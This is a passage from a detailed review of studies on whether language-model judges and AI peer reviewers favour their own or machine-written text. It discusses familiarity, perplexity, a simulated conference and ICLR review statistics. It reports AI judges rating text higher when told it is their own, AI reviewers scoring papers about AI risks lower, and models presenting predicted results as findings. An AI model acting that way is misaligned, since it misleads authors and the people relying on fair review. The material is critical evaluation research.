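The team reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained when the judge's own answer was absent, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The news summaries came from a rerun of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, in which the effect reversed. Both GPT models chose another model's weaker summary more often than their own. Those results rest on 59 summaries for GPT-4 and 114 for GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better,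 so they are weak evidence that the models disfavored their own text, but they do make the original preference doubtful.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to uncertainty, but some of it could be due to familiarity. The replacement answers also came from language models. A judge that favored predictable text, whoever wrote it, could choose those answers for the same reason it chooses its own, and the calculation would then remove that preference too. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large own-model preference in many tasks, but not against a preference that extends to other models' writing.

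Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges were less likely to favor their own wrong answers if they reasoned at length first. With the new baseline as a control, this benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

### Whether models recognize their own text

Models have failed to reliably recognize their own writing in some tests. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with short fables, in which GPT-4 identified its own text less than half the time and did worse than GPT-3.5. Żatuchin cites two later studies, by Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025), that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. If models can't reliably identify their own text, recognition is unlikely to explain self-preference in general.

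Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge story choices instead of prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, and then rated one another's selections on a scale of 1 to 7. The choices differed by model, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. This difference shrank to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections (on every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores).

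However, judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt named another language model as the source, whether or not the label was true. Without the "your own" label, judges in this experiment did not favor their own writing.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study from November, found self-preference even when judges weren't told which model wrote each answer. It compares the rank each judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer, which holds quality fixed. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%. Judges also favored answers from related models by the same developer about as much as their own. This fits familiarity better than recognition, because related models are likely to write alike.

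The medical judges read full answers, while Chae's judges saw only lists of elements that someone else had worded. This may explain why only the medical study found an effect, but another possible reason is that related models could agree on the medical content. Judges that read prose also don't always favor their own. Żatuchin cites a test by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers, and eight favored their own text while nine disfavored it.

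### Familiarity within and between model families

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured preference and predictability in the same experiment. Judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared chatbot answers from those families, but no judge saw its own answers. The researchers took the average support judges gave to their own family's answers and subtracted the average support they gave to other families' answers. This is the same calculation as Żatuchin's γ, with families in place of single models. Judges favored their own family by 6.7 percentage points, and adjusting for human judgments of the answers did not reduce this preference.

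Answers from a judge's own model family were much more predictable to the judge, with an average log probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni's team added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They do not treat this as proof of cause, since predictable answers may share other features that the judges favor. They also measured predictability only in the first 400 characters of each answer.

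The abstracts experiment found no preference for a model's own writing, perhaps because of what the models were comparing. Awuni's judges chose between two machine-written answers, so a small difference in familiarity could decide the outcome. In the abstracts experiment, the alternative was always human-written, and the models may have found every machine-written abstract more predictable than the human one, whichever model wrote it.

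Familiarity can produce a preference that different models mostly share. Suppose an abstract written by model A has a perplexity of 6 for model A and 8 for model B, while a human-written abstract has a perplexity of 15 for both. If both models reward predictability, both will prefer the machine-written abstract, and model A's preference will be only slightly stronger.

This requires different models to find the same texts predictable, and they do. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five open models to calculate the perplexity of more than two million paper abstracts. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Any two models ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings).

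A shared preference can also form before models encounter any machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) found that search systems built on language models rank machine-written documents above human-written ones with similar meaning, and attributes this to the machine text being more predictable (lower perplexity). The systems had learned to associate predictability with relevance from purely human writing, and the bias became visible only when machine-written documents were added. AI reviewers could have acquired a similar bias, although scoring a paper is a different task from matching a document to a search.

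An AI reviewer that rewards predictable text might also penalize human-written papers that report unusual research. When Zhang and Evans replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, so most of the variation in perplexity between abstracts probably came from their content. Abstracts with high perplexity also used more terms associated with new methods and unexpected findings. Human reviewers, by contrast, gave slightly better ratings to papers with higher perplexity among about 8,000 conference papers, though the correlation was as low as 0.03 for one of the models.

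### AI judges and reviews from their own family

AI systems also judge reviews, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether they favor reviews by models from their own family. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers from astrophysics and machine learning and had twelve AI systems review them. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided whether each review had caught the errors. Eight of the twelve systems used models from only one of these companies. For each of the eight, the researchers took the share of errors that the judge from the same company counted as caught and subtracted the average share for the other two judges.

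Self-preference would make this difference positive. The average was −1.4 percentage points for astrophysics (95% interval −2.4 to −0.4) and −0.2 points for machine learning (−1.0 to 0.7). A second test used the cases in which only one judge thought the review had caught the error. By chance, that judge would come from the reviewer's own family a third of the time, and self-preference would raise that share. The share was 17% for astrophysics and 24% for machine learning.

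These judges read reviews, so their results do not show how AI reviewers treat manuscripts from their own family. Personal taste also had little effect on the task, because a judge only had to determine whether a review mentioned a known error. Any two judges' decisions correlated at about 0.9 or higher. Scoring a manuscript is much less clear-cut, so style could influence it more.

Zubeldia and colleagues point out that the test also could not detect a preference shared by all three judges. They checked the judges against a human on only one paper. The annotator, one of the researchers, agreed with the three judges in 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the judges had credited a review with catching an error and the annotator had not. The judges may all be too generous toward machine-written reviews, but five cases from one paper are too few to tell, and the annotator may have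 been wrong.

### The missing test on full papers

None of these studies measured how predictable full papers were to the AI reviewers that scored them. Zhang and Evans come closest, but they used abstracts and compared perplexity with human ratings. The evidence that AI judges reward predictable text comes from other kinds of writing, mainly short chatbot answers.

Researchers could test the effect of familiarity directly by having two or more models rewrite the same human-written papers without changing the research. Each AI reviewer would score every version, and the researchers would measure the reviewer's perplexity on each, which is lower when the text is more predictable to that reviewer. Experts would also rate the versions without knowing who or what wrote them. If familiarity matters, a reviewer should score the more predictable of two versions higher, even when the experts rate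 the two equally. Reviewers that find different versions predictable should also rank the versions differently.

Such a test would probably need open models, because companies do not always release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. It would also have to measure the prose separately from the formulas, tables and references, which make up a large part of many papers. A single average over the whole document could hide the differences in wording that the test is meant to find.

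## A simulated conference with human and machine papers on the same topics

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models draft a paper from the same keywords as each one. A simulated review committee of language models scored all 200 full papers and rated the machine-written ones higher on average. Nobody ran the experiments described in the machine-written papers. The DeepSeek models predicted the results and reported them as findings, so the two groups of papers may differ in quality as well as authorship.

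The study first appeared in October 2025. For a December 2026 revision, the researchers used newer AI reviewers, limited how large an improvement the invented results could show, and drew more cautious conclusions.

### From keywords to a decision

The drafting system started from a human-written paper's keywords. It searched the literature, generated candidate ideas, removed near-duplicates and kept the highest-ranked ones. It then planned experiments and wrote the paper section by section in ICLR's template. For the results section, the researchers supplied the predicted data in the prompt and asked for tables with detailed analysis.

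In early tests by Li and colleagues, AI agents could not run experiments and produce a full paper without human help. That limitation is out of date, since some of the ICLR 2027 submissions described earlier reported that AI had done such work largely on its own.

The committee followed AgentReview, an earlier simulation of peer review. Three AI reviewers each scored the paper from 1 to 10, a model playing the authors answered their criticisms, and the reviewers updated their scores. A model playing the area chair then added its own score. The final score was the average of all seven scores, and a paper needed at least 6 for acceptance. In one example, a paper about the fairness of language models' predictions from tables of data received 6, 4 and 5 from the reviewers, then 6, 5 and 5 after the reply, and 5 from the area chair. Its average was 36 / 7 = 5.14, so the committee rejected it.

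### Scores in the two versions

In the first version, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewing model, human-written papers averaged 5.94 and machine-written papers 6.21. When the researchers compared papers with the same keywords, the machine-written one won 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%, and the rest were ties. The committee accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. (ICLR itself had accepted 41% of the human-written papers.)

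A difference of about a quarter of a point in average score led to a 29-percentage-point difference in acceptance rates because many papers scored close to the threshold of 6. With a higher or lower threshold, the same scores could have produced a much smaller difference in acceptance, so the average scores are a better guide to the size of the effect.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other AI reviewers, using only three of the topics in the first version:

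| Version | AI reviewer | Human-written papers | Machine-written papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| First | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| First | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |
| Revised | GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 |
| Revised | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 |
| Revised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 |

All six reviewers scored the machine-written papers higher than the human-written ones. DeepSeek models had drafted the machine-written papers, so if reviewers strongly preferred their own model's writing, the DeepSeek reviewers should have had the largest gap between the two scores. However, another company's model had the largest gap in both versions. Most of whatever caused the higher scores affected models from all three companies.

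A small own-model preference is still possible. DeepSeek's reviewers may respond less to machine-written papers in general but score papers written by their own model family higher. The experiment used only one writing model, so it cannot separate these two effects.

The effect of limiting the invented gains is also unclear. DeepSeek's gap was smaller in the revised version, but the researchers had changed the reviewing model too. GPT-5.5's gap was larger than ChatGPT-4o's a year earlier, even though the machine-written papers now reported more modest gains.

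None of these gaps measures favoritism as defined earlier, which requires human scores for both groups. The human-written papers had scores from ICLR's reviewers, but no conference had reviewed the machine-written ones. Li and colleagues checked their AI reviewers only against human judgments of human-written papers, so an AI reviewer that passed the check could still misjudge papers with invented results.

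### Why equal quality is doubtful

In this simulation, the human-written papers reported the results of actual experiments, while the machine-written papers reported results that a model had predicted. This difference may have favored the machine-written papers, because ideas often look better before anyone has tried them.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The team compared these scores with earlier ratings of the ideas alone.

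Machine ideas scored higher than human ideas before the experiments but lower afterward. Their average score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the score for human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Overall scores fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for machine ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for human ideas. The final difference was not statistically significant across the 43 projects, but the larger fall for machine ideas was.

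The machine-written papers in the simulation never went through that step. Li's team had taken its idea-generation prompts from the earlier study that supplied the machine ideas for this experiment, but used them with a different model. Current models may produce better ideas than the 2024 model behind those results. But when a model predicts the results of its own idea, those predictions can't show whether the idea works, and limiting the predicted gains only makes them less spectacular.

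AI reviewers may not notice errors in the papers they review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR 2026 submissions, for example by changing a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Two older open models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper's claims. Newer models may do much better, but even catching every contradiction would not expose an invented result that agreed with the rest of the paper.

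Li and colleagues reply that human authors can fabricate results too, and that reviewers can rarely tell. Conferences do not require authors to release code or data at review time, and only about half of the papers accepted at ICLR 2024 came with code. This is a good defense of the simulation as a warning that AI reviewers may accept papers with convincing invented results ahead of honest work.

The simulated conference offers only limited support for the claim that AI reviewers favor machine writing, because a human author who invented equally impressive results might have received the same high score. To isolate authorship, Li and colleagues would need human-written papers with predicted results, or machine-written papers that reported real experiments. They considered having the model write up the ideas in the human-written papers, but decided against it because the model might extract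 those ideas inaccurately and they wanted to test the whole process, including the choice of idea. Their comparison therefore reflects all the differences between the two kinds of paper, not only the prose.

### What blind readers preferred

To find out whether people shared the AI reviewers' preference, the team picked the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. The machine-written papers in these pairs had an average score of 6.5, compared with 5.68 for the human-written ones. Thirteen people with at least graduate-level training in computer science read the papers without being told which a model had written. Ten were volunteers and three were co-authors of the study, and seven of the thirteen had reviewed papers before.

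Two people judged each pair, for a total of 30 judgments. They chose the human-written paper 17 times and the machine-written paper 10 times, and called the other 3 ties. According to the study's project page, *LLM REVal*, the AI reviewers had rated the machine-written paper higher in every pair.

Li and colleagues write that this check rules out the possibility that the machine-written papers were simply stronger. The sample is too small for that. A sign test leaves out the ties and asks how often 27 coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10, in either direction:

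p = 2 × [C(27, 17) + C(27, 18) + … + C(27, 27)] / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.25

C(27, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads in 27 tosses. If readers had no preference, a split this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. This figure makes the evidence for a preference look stronger than it is, because it treats the judgments as independent when most pairs contributed two. The two readers of a pair agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the second judgment added less information than one on a new pair would have.

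The choice of pairs also exaggerates the disagreement between people and AI reviewers. AI scores contain random error, which tends to favor the machine-written paper in the pairs with the largest machine leads. Suppose the two papers in each of the 100 pairs were equally good and the AI reviewer had no favoritism, but its score gaps varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The 15 pairs with the largest machine leads would still have an average lead of about 0.8 points, almost the same as in the study. The AI reviewer would appear to favor machine-written papers because it would have preferred them in all 15 pairs, while people would have split about evenly.

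However, the selection does not explain why readers leaned toward the human-written papers. If AI scores contain any information about quality, machine-written papers should do better in these 15 pairs than in the other 85, so readers might favor human-written papers more strongly across the whole set. A random sample of pairs would have tested this and allowed a direct comparison with the AI reviewers' 66% to 26%.

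The preparation of the papers could have affected the result in either direction. The team removed figures and appendices from the human-written papers, and the passages that referred to them, because these would have revealed which papers were human-written. This probably made those papers less convincing. But some readers may have recognized the machine prose anyway and marked it down, and the three co-authors knew what the study was about.

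### Differences in language

In the first version, Li and colleagues blamed the score gap on a bias toward language typical of models and a bias against critical statements. In the revised version, they present both as patterns associated with the scores, without claiming to have found the causes.

The first version reported these averages for the two groups, and correlations between each feature and the AI score across all 200 papers:

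| Feature | Human-written | Machine-written | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Words per sentence | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.26 | 0.43 | +0.28 |
| Reading grade level | 11.5 | 13.3 | +0.19 |
| Subordinate clause ratio | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

The machine-written papers were shorter, with shorter sentences and a more varied vocabulary. They also had a higher reading grade level, which rises with sentence and word length, so the higher grade must come from longer words. Sentences of 9 to 12 words are unusually short for research papers, so the counts may include headings, formulas or table entries. Small differences between the groups could therefore come from formatting.

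Length explains little of the difference in vocabulary, although longer texts do repeat more words. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), a study of social media posts, warns that length affects this kind of measure. A typical human-written paper contained about 0.26 × 5,548 ≈ 1,440 different words. Even cutting it to 4,615 words while keeping all 1,440 would raise the share only to 0.31, far below 0.43. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for short texts, using a measure that counts different words within a moving window and so depends much less on length. Model-written texts averaged 43.0 and human-written texts 38.5.

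These correlations can't show that AI reviewers reward varied vocabulary. Half of the 200 papers were machine-written, and those papers had higher scores and more varied vocabulary. Any feature that distinguishes the two groups would correlate with the score, even if the reviewers ignored it and responded only to the impressive invented results. A fairer test would calculate the correlations within each group. Even the strongest correlation, 0.28, corresponds to only about 8% of the variation in scores.

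### Polishing the human-written papers

The polishing test gives better evidence that wording matters. A model reworded human-written papers one paragraph at a time, with instructions to preserve the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The polished papers also became more like the machine-written ones in vocabulary, length and reading level. Because the research stayed the same, invented results cannot explain the increase.

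The increase is almost as large as the original gap between human-written and machine-written papers, but wording may not explain nearly all of the gap. In the first version, human-written papers as a whole averaged 5.94 before any polishing, so the polished papers seem to have started with lower scores. If the researchers chose them for their low scores, some had probably been unlucky, and their scores would have risen on a second reading even without changes. Scoring the unpolished versions again would show by how much. Still, scores tended to rise as the model polished more of the text, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

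Either polish or familiarity could explain the effect, because Li's team did not ask people to rate the polished papers and did not measure perplexity.

### Revising rejected papers

A model revised each rejected paper up to five times in response to the AI reviews, and the committee scored each new version. In the first version of the study, the first revision raised the average score of 22 machine-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of 35 human-written papers from 5.66 to 6.02. The human-written papers gained slightly more, 0.36 points compared with 0.30.

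Part of this improvement is probably the same selection effect as in the human check. DeepSeek-R1 had rejected these papers, so its original scores for them were more likely to be too low than too high. When other models scored the 22 machine-written papers, the results were quite different:

| AI reviewer | Original papers | Revised papers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 |
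| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 |

The other three models already gave the original papers an average score above 6, and the revisions raised their scores by only about 0.1 points on average. This is a better estimate of how much the revisions helped, because those models had no part in choosing the papers. The revisions also fixed some real problems. Two co-authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that the revisions had improved the text for 81 of 174 criticisms that a change in the text could address. Another 56 criticisms called for work beyond rewriting, such as new comparisons or experiments with other models.

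The committee had accepted every machine-written paper after two revisions, but it was still rejecting 5% of the human-written ones after five. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that AI reviewers undervalue certain research, noting that ICLR had accepted one of the rejected papers. But ICLR's reviewers had given these papers only about 5 out of 10, so most of the rejections are not clearly mistakes. The papers' subject matter is more useful evidence, since many of the low-scoring ones dealt with bias, risks, attacks or the limitations of AI systems.

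### Lower scores for papers about risks and limitations

The researchers first examined this pattern by counting negative words, such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation", in the papers' abstracts. Human-written papers with more of these words tended to get lower AI scores, while machine-written papers with more of them got higher scores. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to framing. The machine-written abstracts kept a positive tone however many negative words they contained, whereas some human-written papers were mainly critical.

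This count was a crude way to find critical papers, because the word list also included "gap", "drop", "challenging" and "sparsity", which appear in many papers that don't criticize anything. It also didn't show that the low scores were wrong, since human reviewers might have rated the same papers just as low.

The revised version deals with the second problem by comparing human-written papers about risks and limitations with other human-written papers that received equal scores from human reviewers. AI reviewers still gave the papers about risks and limitations lower scores. Neither general leniency nor a difference in quality that the human reviewers noticed can explain this. This is the study's best-controlled comparison with human judgment, but it concerns how AI reviewers respond to a paper's subject rather than to who wrote it.

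The finding could still explain part of the gap between human-written and machine-written papers. Li and colleagues observed that the drafting models mostly produced positive ideas, so the human-written group probably contained more critical papers even though the keywords matched. If, for example, a fifth of the human-written papers were critical and each lost half a point for it, the human average would fall by 0.1 points, more than half of the gap DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed, even with no preference for machine-written prose. The researchers could test this by excluding the critical papers, or by having the drafting model write papers that report a problem and offer no solution.

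## Real conference reviews and the role of paper quality

The AI reviewers in the simulated conference preferred machine-written papers, but those papers reported invented results. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of a real submission and a review that a conference used to judge it. They conclude that differences in paper quality explain why their raw averages also look like favoritism.

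The data come from ICLR 2024 and 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICLR matters most because it keeps rejected papers public, whereas about 95% of the available papers from the other two conferences had been accepted. Most of the analysis concerns AI-assisted reviews, in which a human was responsible for each score. A smaller experiment used GPT-4o as the reviewer.

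### Detecting machine text from word frequencies

Sharma's group had to infer from the text which authors and reviewers had used AI. Their detector, which Liang and colleagues developed, relies on the fact that language models use some words more often than researchers do. It has two sets of word frequencies, one from human-written computer science abstracts and one from machine paraphrases of those abstracts. These give each sentence xᵢ a probability P(xᵢ) under human word use and Q(xᵢ) under machine word use. The detector treats a document as a mixture of the two and looks for the machine share α that makes the whole text most probable, which is the value that maximizes

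Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

If three of a document's ten sentences are five times as probable under machine word use, and the other seven are five times as probable under human word use, the best-fitting α is 0.20. With two machine-sounding sentences and eight human-sounding ones, it is 0.05. The estimate is lower than the share of machine-sounding sentences because people sometimes write such sentences too.

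Sharma and colleagues counted a text as AI-assisted if its α was above 0.15. In what follows, "human papers" are those below this threshold. At ICLR 2025, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews were above the threshold.

The threshold does not distinguish an AI-assisted paper that a model partly drafted, say by a third, from one that it polished throughout. The detector can also miss machine text, because its word frequencies for such text come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and other models may use different words. Some "human" papers and reviews therefore probably contain machine text. Such errors mix the groups, which tends to shrink any measured difference between them.

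### Four averages and a regression

The average ICLR scores for 2024 and 2025 were:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted papers got lower scores from both kinds of reviewer. But AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human ones, and by a larger margin for AI-assisted papers. The favoritism calculation introduced earlier gives 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38 points.

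Some research areas may have both more AI use and different typical scores. To adjust for this, Sharma's group fitted a regression:

rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + research area + noise

P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 for a human one, and R is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 for a human one. β₁ is how much higher or lower human reviewers score AI-assisted papers than human ones. β₂ is how much more leniently AI-assisted reviews score human papers than human reviews do. The product PR is 1 only when both the paper and the review are AI-assisted, so its coefficient β₃, the interaction term, is how much that leniency increases when the paper is AI-assisted.

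The estimates were −0.96 for β₁, +0.25 for β₂ and +0.376 for β₃, with a 95% interval for β₃ of 0.221 to 0.532. Adjusting for research area barely changed β₃, which would be exactly the 0.38 from the table without the adjustment. Research area is a weak control, though, since two papers on the same subject can differ greatly in quality.

### Two reviews of the same paper

The regression can mislead because it compares reviews of different papers. For example, one AI-assisted paper might deserve a 3 and another a 6. If the weaker paper happens to get only human reviews and the better one only AI-assisted reviews, the AI-assisted reviews will look three points more generous, even though every reviewer was accurate.

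To avoid this problem, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 ICLR papers that had both human and AI-assisted reviews and subtracted each paper's average human score from its average AI-assisted score. The difference averaged 0.340 points for the 405 AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for the 10,540 human-written papers. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers was therefore only 0.096 points, about a quarter of the regression's estimate. The p-value was 0.058 in a one-sided test of whether AI-assisted papers gained more. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

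Nearly all of this drop came from the AI-assisted papers. Leniency toward human papers stayed at about 0.25 points, while leniency toward AI-assisted papers fell from 0.63 to 0.34. One likely reason is that some very weak AI-assisted papers had only human reviews. Those papers lower the human average of 4.15 in the regression but are excluded from the paired comparison.

The paired comparison may understate favoritism, however, because only the final scores were available. ICLR reviewers can see one another's reviews and change their scores during the discussion. According to earlier work that Sharma's group cites, 75% to 81% of reviews stay the same, and the changes tend to bring reviewers closer to agreement. If an AI-assisted review was too generous at first, the discussion may have corrected part of the error.

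The reviews also rate separate aspects of each paper, and these ratings do not clearly show that AI-assisted reviews reward polish. AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers an extra 0.080 points for soundness (on a scale of 1 to 4, p = 0.029) but only 0.036 for presentation, where a reward for fluent prose should show most clearly. Among accepted papers, the extra was larger for presentation (0.178) than for soundness (0.114). With so many ratings tested, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

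### Accepted papers

If the extra leniency depends on a paper's quality, it should change when the weak papers are left out. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with accepted ICLR papers only and found no significant effect. They describe the results from NeurIPS and ICML, where nearly all available papers had been accepted, as similar. The estimates of β₃ were:

| Papers | Rating scale | Extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers | 95% interval | p |
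|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and 2025, accepted only | 1–10 | +0.134 | −0.120 to 0.387 | 0.30 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 1–10 | +0.281 | −0.139 to 0.701 | 0.19 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1–6 | +0.183 | 0.017 to 0.348 | 0.03 |
| ICML 2025 | 1–5 | +0.085 | −0.107 to 0.278 | 0.39 |

Calling this result "null" overstates the evidence against favoritism. All four estimates are positive, and the one for NeurIPS 2025 is statistically significant. That estimate, 0.183 points, is equivalent to about 0.33 points on ICLR's longer scale. But one significant result in four could be chance, and when Sharma's group compared reviews of the same NeurIPS 2025 papers, the difference was no longer significant (+0.151, p = 0.096).

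The interval for accepted ICLR papers reaches 0.387, so it does not rule out the 0.376 from the first regression. Only 164 of the 23,590 reviews of these papers were AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers. Selecting papers by acceptance also selects them partly by the review scores being studied.

### Papers grouped by quality

A more direct test groups all ICLR papers by quality. For each paper, Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review and used its score as the measure of quality. They then repeated the paired comparison within each group, using the remaining reviews:

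| Score in the set-aside review | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers | p | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 | 0.33 | ±0.22 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 | 0.29 | ±0.36 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 | 0.52 | ±0.36 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 | 0.14 | ±0.55 |

None of the differences is significant. The margins in the last column are this report's estimates, not the study's. They assume that the gap between a paper's AI-assisted and human scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across papers. With 29 papers, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 1.5 / √29 = 0.55 points, so favoritism of half a point among the best papers could easily go undetected.

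Combining the four groups gives a more informative estimate. Weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, the extra leniency averages 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.16. The paired data are therefore consistent with favoritism of up to about 0.2 points but hard to reconcile with 0.376.

### Leniency toward weak papers

AI-assisted reviews scored papers in the lowest quality group about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but this difference shrank to almost nothing for better papers. AI-assisted papers were also more likely to be weak. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews therefore appear to favor AI-assisted papers, when they are actually generous to weak papers whether or not AI helped write them.

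The counts in the table make it possible to check how large this effect can be. Of the AI-assisted papers, 173 out of 333 (52%) were in the lowest group, compared with 2,595 out of 9,436 human papers (28%). If AI-assisted reviews added 0.45 points to papers in that group and nothing to any others, the average gain would be:

- AI-assisted papers: 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points
- Human papers: 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.12 points

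Leniency toward weak papers produces a difference of 0.11 points without any favoritism. This is enough to explain the 0.096 points in the paired comparison, but it is less than a third of the 0.376 points in the regression. The rest of the regression figure disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, which suggests that it came from differences between the AI-assisted papers that received each kind of review.

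### An AI reviewer that gives every paper 6.5

The score in an AI-assisted review may be the reviewer's own, the model's or a compromise between the two. To see how a model scores papers by itself, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the PDFs of 540 ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of them AI-assisted, along with the conference's reviewer guidelines. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews.

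GPT-4o's ratings were almost all between 6 and 7, whether human reviewers thought the paper was good or bad. (The form allowed 6 and 8 but not 7, so this range presumably describes averages.) This rating compression can look like favoritism. Consider an AI reviewer that gives every paper 6.5 without reading it:

| | Human score | AI score | AI score minus human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 6.5 | 1.38 |
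| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 6.5 | 2.35 |

The reviewer appears to favor one group by 2.35 − 1.38 = 0.97 points, although it cannot favor either. This gap equals the difference between human reviewers' scores for the two groups, 5.12 − 4.15. An AI reviewer that ignores quality will always seem to favor whichever group human reviewers score lower.

Most AI reviewers give better papers higher scores, but the difference is too small. If an AI reviewer's average score rises by s points for each one-point rise in the human score, its apparent favoritism is (1 − s) × 0.97. The reviewer that always gives 6.5 has an s of 0. If a reviewer's scores rise point for point with human scores, s is 1 and it shows no apparent favoritism, even if it scores every paper two points higher than humans do.

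GPT-4o scored AI-assisted papers 2.248 points above human reviewers and human papers 1.623 points above them, an apparent favoritism of 0.625 points (p = 0.002). Compression can account for all of this favoritism. Adding GPT-4o's leniency to the human averages gives a GPT-4o score of about 6.74 for all human papers and 7.18 for the accepted ones. Between these two groups, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.44 points and the human score by 1.35, so s is about 0.32. An impartial reviewer with that much compression would have an apparent favoritism of 0.68 × 0.97 = 0.66 points, slightly more than GPT-4o's. This is a rough check, since the human averages cover two years and GPT-4o reviewed samples from one.

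Among accepted papers, human reviewers gave AI-assisted and human-written papers almost the same average score (6.48 and 6.47), so compression should produce no apparent favoritism there. GPT-4o's apparent favoritism toward AI-assisted papers was −0.038 points in a sample of 375 accepted papers, and 0.025 and 0.015 points in similar samples from NeurIPS and ICML. These results fit compression much better than a preference for machine prose, which should also have raised the scores of accepted AI-assisted papers.

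Even with much milder compression, where an impartial AI reviewer's scores rose half as fast as human ones (an s of 0.5), the reviewer would still seem to favor the AI-assisted papers in Sharma's study by about 0.5 points. A study of favoritism therefore has to compare machine-written and human-written papers with similar human scores, or adjust for compression in another way.

### What the quality explanation leaves open

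When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately within each quality group, the interaction term was about 0.1 in the lowest group, about 0.5 in the middle groups, where it was significant, and about 0.2 in the highest. This pattern does not fit their explanation well. If leniency toward weak papers were responsible for the apparent favoritism, the term should be close to zero in every group. In their summary, they still attribute the overall effect mainly to low-quality papers.

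The grouping is imperfect because a single review is a noisy measure of quality. A score of 5 may come from a fair reviewer of an average paper or a generous reviewer of a weak one. AI-assisted papers are weaker overall, so those in the middle groups are probably weaker than the human-written papers in the same group. Leniency toward weak papers would then still create some apparent favoritism toward AI-assisted papers within a group, but less than half a point, because the leniency was at most about half a point.

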